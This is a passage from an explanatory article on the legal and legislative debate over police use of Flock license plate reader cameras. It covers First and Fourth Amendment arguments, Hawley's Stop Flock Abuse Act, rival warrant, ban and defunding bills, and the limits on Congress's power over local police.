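Church is the only one of the three destinations in Hawley's best-known line that the Constitution singles out. The First Amendment protects the free exercise of religion, as well as speech and peaceful assembly. The Supreme Court has also read it to protect association, which means joining with others to express or pursue shared beliefs.

The leading case is *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state, some of whom had lost jobs or faced threats after their membership became known. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the group did not have to hand over the list, because disclosure would probably drive members away. Police who collected the license plates in a church parking lot every Sunday would have something close to a membership list without asking the church for one.

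In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), Muslims in New Jersey alleged that New York police had spied on them because of their religion, in part by recording the plates of people arriving at mosques. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia let their First Amendment and equal protection claims proceed. They did not have to show that reading a plate was a Fourth Amendment search, because their complaint was that police had singled them out for their faith.

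A First Amendment claim against a camera network that records everyone is much harder to win. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by political activists who said an Army surveillance program discouraged them from speaking, because they had not shown that it had harmed them or was about to. A churchgoer who merely knows that Flock has a camera down the road would face the same objection. A congregation would have a stronger claim if it could show that police had searched for the cars at its services and that people had stopped coming.

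Police seem to run searches aimed at political activity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found hundreds of searches related to demonstrations in logs covering 3,900 agencies, according to the Innocence Project. Some may have concerned violence at a protest, which police can investigate, but the brief reasons officers gave may not show which ones did.

Abortion patients and gun owners would have to rely on other rights. The federal Constitution has not protected abortion since 2022, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that year that the right to interstate travel would stop a state from barring its residents from going elsewhere for one. The Second Amendment protects gun ownership, but it is less clear that it protects visits to gun shows from being recorded. The Fourth Amendment argument covers all these people equally, which is probably why Booker and Hawley could agree on it.

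The mention of church in Hawley's letter helps his Fourth Amendment argument by showing why a record of someone's movements can be sensitive, though the letter makes no First Amendment claim. Justice Sotomayor connected the two amendments in *Jones*, writing that awareness of government monitoring "chills associational and expressive freedoms."

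## What Congress could require whatever the courts decide

The Fourth Amendment sets a minimum, and Congress may require more. It could make police get a warrant for every historical query even if the Supreme Court held that no query is a search. Senators who see a constitutional problem therefore have good reason to legislate instead of waiting for the courts, which have disagreed since *Chatrie* and may take years to settle the question. No federal statute specifically addresses police use of plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026), though some states have their own rules.

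According to press reports, Hawley's bill would not require a warrant. The best-known bills that would require one apply directly only to federal agencies, while most police who use Flock are local.

### How Congress regulated wiretapping

Congress protected phone calls from wiretapping when the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Court ruled that federal agents did not search a Seattle bootlegger when they tapped his phone lines, because they had not entered his property. Six years later, Congress made it illegal to intercept a call and disclose its contents without the sender's permission. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court applied that statute to federal agents and threw out their wiretap evidence, even though *Olmstead* was still the law.

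Congress replaced this rule with the Wiretap Act of 1968, six months after *Katz*. To tap a phone, police must show a judge probable cause, as they would for any warrant. They must also be investigating a crime listed in the act and explain why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous. An order lasts at most 30 days unless the judge extends it. Anyone who taps a phone illegally can go to prison for up to five years, and the victim can sue. The act also covers state and local police, who can tap phones only if their state has a wiretap law that meets the federal standards.

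In *Jones*, Justice Alito cited the federal Wiretap Act as an example of a legislature responding to new surveillance technology. A plate-reader law modeled on it would require a judge's order to search historical plate data, bar courts from admitting evidence that police obtained without one, and let drivers sue over violations. Hawley's bill does not appear to do any of these things.

### Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act

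Hawley announced the Stop Flock Abuse Act on September 30, a week after the hearing. Smalley, Hardin (2026), in *U.S. Senator Josh Hawley to introduce Stop Flock Abuse Act*, and Cox (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage*, describe the following provisions:

- **Searches.** Officers would need written approval before each search. The system would log searches, and supervisors would routinely audit them.
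- **Retention.** Agencies would have to delete drivers' data after ten days, with exceptions for active investigations.
- **Sharing.** Camera companies and local governments could not sell or share the data with anyone outside government. The bill would also keep it from third-party vendors and exempt it from public records requests.
- **Security.** Companies would have to encrypt the data, store it only in the United States and avoid hardware and software from foreign adversaries.
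- **Facial recognition.** The networks could not use it.

None of the three reporters mentions a warrant, a penalty for breaking the rules or a right for drivers to sue. Reports conflict on whether Hawley has introduced the bill. Hardin still described it in the future tense on October 4, and no reporter gives a bill number, so Hawley had probably not filed it by then.

Hawley's bill has no warrant requirement, which is hard to reconcile with his own argument. He cites James Otis's speech against the writs of assistance, and Otis wanted a judge to approve each search on sworn suspicion. Reporters do not say who would give the written approval in Hawley's bill, but if it is a police supervisor, the department would be approving its own searches. Supervisor audits would also leave police to catch their own wrongdoing, the arrangement Hawley criticized at the hearing.

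The ten-day limit would make more difference. San Jose keeps readings for 30 days and Norfolk for 21, so both would have to delete them much sooner. At the rate Norfolk's cameras recorded Lee Schmidt, an officer could see about 35 readings of his car instead of 74. Ten days include at most two Sundays, so it would also be harder to work out where someone worships. The limit's effect would depend heavily on the exception, because an agency with many active investigations might try to keep nearly everything.

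Unlike the Fourth Amendment, the sharing rule would address Hawley's worry that companies will find commercial uses for the data. But it covers only sharing outside government. An officer in one state could apparently still search readings from another, so the national pool Hawley objects to would remain.

The exemption from public records requests would sensibly prevent a stalker from getting a victim's plate readings from a city. But if "driver data" includes the logs of police searches, the exemption could also hide misuse. A citizen caught the Milwaukee officer through a public website.

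A statute without a warrant requirement could make it harder for defendants to benefit from a later victory in court. If Congress allowed queries with a supervisor's approval and the Supreme Court then required warrants, prosecutors would argue that evidence from earlier queries is admissible under the good-faith rule because officers had relied on the act. Congress could avoid this by stating in the act that a supervisor's approval does not replace any warrant the Constitution requires.

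### Flock's safeguards and its reply to Hawley

Flock could accept most of Hawley's provisions without changing much. It already encrypts its images and logs searches, and its new seven-day default is shorter than his ten-day limit. Dan Haley, its chief legal officer, wrote to Hawley that privacy should not "depend on one vendor's good judgment" and that Flock supports "clear, sensible legislation" (Meyer, 2026, *Bipartisan backlash against a technology that has been abused by law enforcement*). Flock supports a federal framework but opposes a warrant requirement, the rule that would restrict police most. It spent $430,000 on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and hired two more firms in August.

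Flock announced its own safeguards on August 13, after a *Washington Post* investigation found at least 50 officers who had been charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. Besides the shorter default, Flock promised to require its police customers to use Audit Assistance, a tool that flags abnormal searches. It also said it would automatically lock out users for abnormal activity and require a case code for every search by the end of the year, according to Webull. Departments could choose which offenses other agencies may search their data for. For example, a city could allow searches for stolen cars but block immigration searches.

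Garrett Langley told the *Post* that he had hoped state and local lawmakers would make Flock's optional protections mandatory, but "they haven't." His criticism is fair, but it is also an admission that Flock had sold the system for years with those protections off unless a customer chose them.

Flock said that roughly 90% of searches happen within a week of the data's collection. If so, the new default hinders police little, and longer retention mostly helps with the remaining tenth of searches. Flock also introduced Evidence Mode, which preserves data when an officer ties a search to a case number. The ACLU called the shorter default a possible "step in the right direction" in *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, though it recommends 48 hours. The group warned that Evidence Mode could make retention worse if it saves everything a search touches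 instead of only the readings relevant to a case.

The ACLU was more dismissive of the case codes. Flock introduced a filter in June 2025 to block prohibited searches, but officers got past it by entering "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason. A drop-down menu then replaced the text box. The ACLU says the menu simply gave officers a list of acceptable answers. A case code is harder to invent only if someone checks that the case exists and relates to the search.

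There is little evidence on the audit tool, but some of it is favorable. Webull credits it with finding the St. Charles County employee who searched for personal reasons. The ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool could be catching 95% of them or 5%. The Institute for Justice (2026) called the whole package "window dressing." Its lawyers said Norfolk's auditors are understaffed and Flock's proposals do not contain the word "warrant."

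### Bills with warrant rules, bans or funding limits

The Institute for Justice supports a warrant requirement, which Flock rejects. In September the institute released a revised model law, which its legislative counsel, Alasdair Whitney, presented at the Senate hearing. According to Roll Call, officials would usually need a warrant to access historical location data under the model law. It also limits data sharing, data retention and the use of current data. Whitney told the senators that a warrant requirement was "the bare minimum" and that Congress could make federal police funding depend on states and cities adopting similar rules.

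The table compares the model law with Hawley's bill and the main bills from other members. A dash means published summaries describe no such rule.

| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Lookups of past readings | Retention | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act | Camera companies and police agencies | Written approval | 10 days, except in active investigations | Search logs and supervisor audits |
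| Institute for Justice model law | Governments that adopt it | Warrant in most cases | Limited | — |
| Self's PRIVACY Act | Federal agencies | Warrant, except in emergencies | 30 days for data obtained with a warrant, with exceptions | — |
| Steube's FLAFO Act | Federal agencies and police with Justice Department grants | Warrant, with exceptions | — | Loss of grants |
| Burchett's Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act | Federal agencies and recipients of federal money | Ban on federal access | 30 days to delete data obtained anyway | Courts could not use the data |
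| Massie's Flock-Off Act | Federal agencies and recipients of federal money | — | — | Loss of program funds until repayment |
| Krishnamoorthi's bill | States that receive certain transportation funds | Only for tolls, stolen vehicles and missing persons | — | Loss of funds |
| Ban Flock Act (Sanders, Merkley and Ocasio-Cortez) | Federal agencies and recipients of federal grants | Near-total ban on federal access | — | Lawsuits and loss of grants |

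Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, has introduced the PRIVACY Act, which would require federal agents to get a warrant before searching plate data collected by state and local systems. Local police could still search without one. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces the PRIVACY Act* (2026), from Self's office, says the bill "codifies the Supreme Court rulings." That is too strong, because the Court has not ruled on plate readers. But the bill is a clear example of how Congress could extend a rule from phone records to cars without waiting for the justices.

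Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, introduced the bill closest to Whitney's proposal. It would require federal agencies to get a warrant and make Justice Department grants to local police depend on "substantially similar" rules, according to his office's *Rep. Steube Introduces FLAFO Act to Rein In Warrantless ‘Flock Safety’ Surveillance*. The Atlanta Focal reports that the bill makes exceptions for certain defense and security agencies, emergencies such as terrorism, and missing-person cases. Another House bill, H.R. 8470, would require police to get a warrant for some data held by third parties and would not exempt plate readings, according to the Congressional Research Service.

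A bill from Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, would bar federal agencies from using the cameras at all. It names Flock cameras, and any data an agency got anyway could not be used in court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Your car is being tracked without a warrant*. The Ban Flock Act would also largely bar federal agencies from using the cameras or their data. Meyer reported that it would let individuals and state attorneys general sue over violations, which the summaries of the other bills don't mention. Sanders considers a ban more effective than Hawley's approach because he thinks the cameras would be hard to regulate once they are in wide use.

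The other main approach is to cut off federal money. The bill from Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, would bar the use of federal funds for the cameras, software subscriptions or data-sharing arrangements. State and local recipients would have 180 days to shut down systems paid for with federal money, according to *Reps. Massie, Burlison Introduce Legislation to Defund Surveillance State Cameras* (2026), from Rep. Eric Burlison's office. Massie says the bill withholds money from cities that "deploy Flock cameras," but the listed provisions are narrower and seem not to affect a city that pays for its own cameras. They also exempt toll readers and any cameras within a mile of the northern or southern border. King (2026), in *Republican Anti-Flock Bill Might Ban All Automated Traffic Enforcement*, warned that a Republican funding bill of this kind could also cover red-light and speed cameras.

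Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi's bill is stricter about what local police may do. They could still look for stolen cars and missing people, which are among the easiest uses to defend, but not for a murder suspect. In May, Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Jesús García, an Illinois Democrat, offered a highway-bill amendment that would have allowed recipients of federal highway money to use plate readers only for tolls. More than 40 groups supported it, according to EPIC (2026). The FBI was reportedly seeking wider access to plate data at the time, according to Police1's *Bill amendment would limit police use of LPRs nationwide*.

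Other senators have asked for less. One bill, S. 3997, would require reports on data collection at Customs and Border Protection checkpoints, including the use of plate readers. A House bill would have the agency upgrade its readers at ports of entry, so not everyone in Congress opposes the technology.

None of these bills was close to becoming law. Massie's was in the House oversight committee, according to PolicySoup's *Flock-Off Act*, and Meyer thought Congress was unlikely to take up the Ban Flock Act this year. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

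### What Congress can require of local police

The Washington Times (2026) pointed out in August that no pending bill would ban the cameras outright. Even the Ban Flock Act would let a city keep them if it gave up federal grants. Whether a federal ban would be constitutional depends on how Congress wrote it, though Kirkwood (2026) writes in *Resistance to Flock’s Eye of Sauron Grows in Congress* that a ban would be unconstitutional.

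Congress cannot order state or local officials to carry out a federal program, a rule called the anti-commandeering doctrine. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it ruled that Congress also cannot forbid state legislatures to legalize something, in that case sports betting. A federal law ordering every state to outlaw plate readers would fail for the same reason.

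But the doctrine does not exempt states from federal rules about their own data. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), South Carolina challenged the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which limits how states disclose personal information in their motor vehicle records. The Court unanimously upheld the act. It accepted that state employees would have to spend time complying, but reasoned that the act regulated states as owners of databases and did not make them police anyone else. The act also restricted private companies that resold the records.

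This ruling strongly supports Hawley's ban on selling or sharing plate data, and probably his deletion deadline. A warrant rule for local police is less certain, because in *Murphy* the Court explained *Condon* partly on the ground that the act applied to states and private parties alike, and a rule about police queries would apply only to governments. Congress could reduce the risk by regulating Flock, for example by forbidding any company to run a historical query for police without proof of a warrant. Flock is a private business selling across state lines, so the commandeering doctrine would not protect it.

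Congress also has power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies the Fourth Amendment to the states. But the Supreme Court held in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997) that Congress may use this power only to prevent or remedy violations of rights as the courts define them. If the courts decided that queries are not searches, Congress would have to rely mainly on its power over interstate commerce.

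Making rules a condition of federal money avoids most of these problems, because a state can decline the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The condition must be clear, related to the purpose of the funds, and not coercive. In 2012, the Court found that Congress had coerced states by threatening to take away all their Medicaid money, more than a tenth of an average state's budget, unless they expanded the program.

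Steube's condition looks safest under these cases, since it ties police grants to rules for police. Krishnamoorthi's is more debatable because plate readers stand beside roads, but police use them to solve crimes rather than to make driving safer. The Ban Flock Act carries the greatest risk if it would cut off all federal funding, as *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, seems to suggest. Meyer describes a condition on grants from the Justice Department and other agencies, which would be easier to defend if each grant had some connection to surveillance.

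Funding conditions also work only when a city values the money more than the cameras. A city might give up a small police grant to keep its cameras, but it almost certainly would not give up its highway money.

### Urgent cases and continued collection

Whitney told the senators that his model law would not stop police from finding "a missing child or a stolen car." He is probably right, but he chose the easiest cases, which an emergency exception and hot-list alerts would mostly cover. The Wiretap Act lets specially designated officials start a tap immediately in an emergency if they apply for an order within 48 hours. Congress could also write this rule for plate searches, so that deputies chasing a hit-and-run driver would not have to wait for a judge.

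A warrant rule would mainly hinder ordinary investigations in which a detective has a lead but not yet probable cause. By Flock's figure, about 90% of searches cover readings less than a week old. A rule that applied only to older data would therefore leave most searches alone, but one that applied from the first day could affect nearly all of them. The lawyers suing San Jose propose a 24-hour grace period. To judge that compromise, Congress would need to know how many searches happen within 24 hours, which Flock's figure does not show.

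The opposite objection is that a warrant requirement would leave the cameras recording everyone. Chad Marlow of the ACLU told Smalley that the only way to keep people fully safe from plate readers is "with a ban." The stored readings could still be stolen or misused later, and officers who type "hehehe" into a search box may not respect a new rule. Whitney answered that he was not asking anyone to "turn the cameras off." He sees the main danger as police searching the record without a judge's approval, which a warrant rule addresses directly.

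A very short retention period would largely meet Marlow's objection without a ban. New Hampshire's three-minute limit leaves time for an alert about a stolen car but almost no history to search or steal. Under that rule, though, the deputies in Pinal County would have had only three minutes to start looking for the driver who hit the child before the record was deleted.
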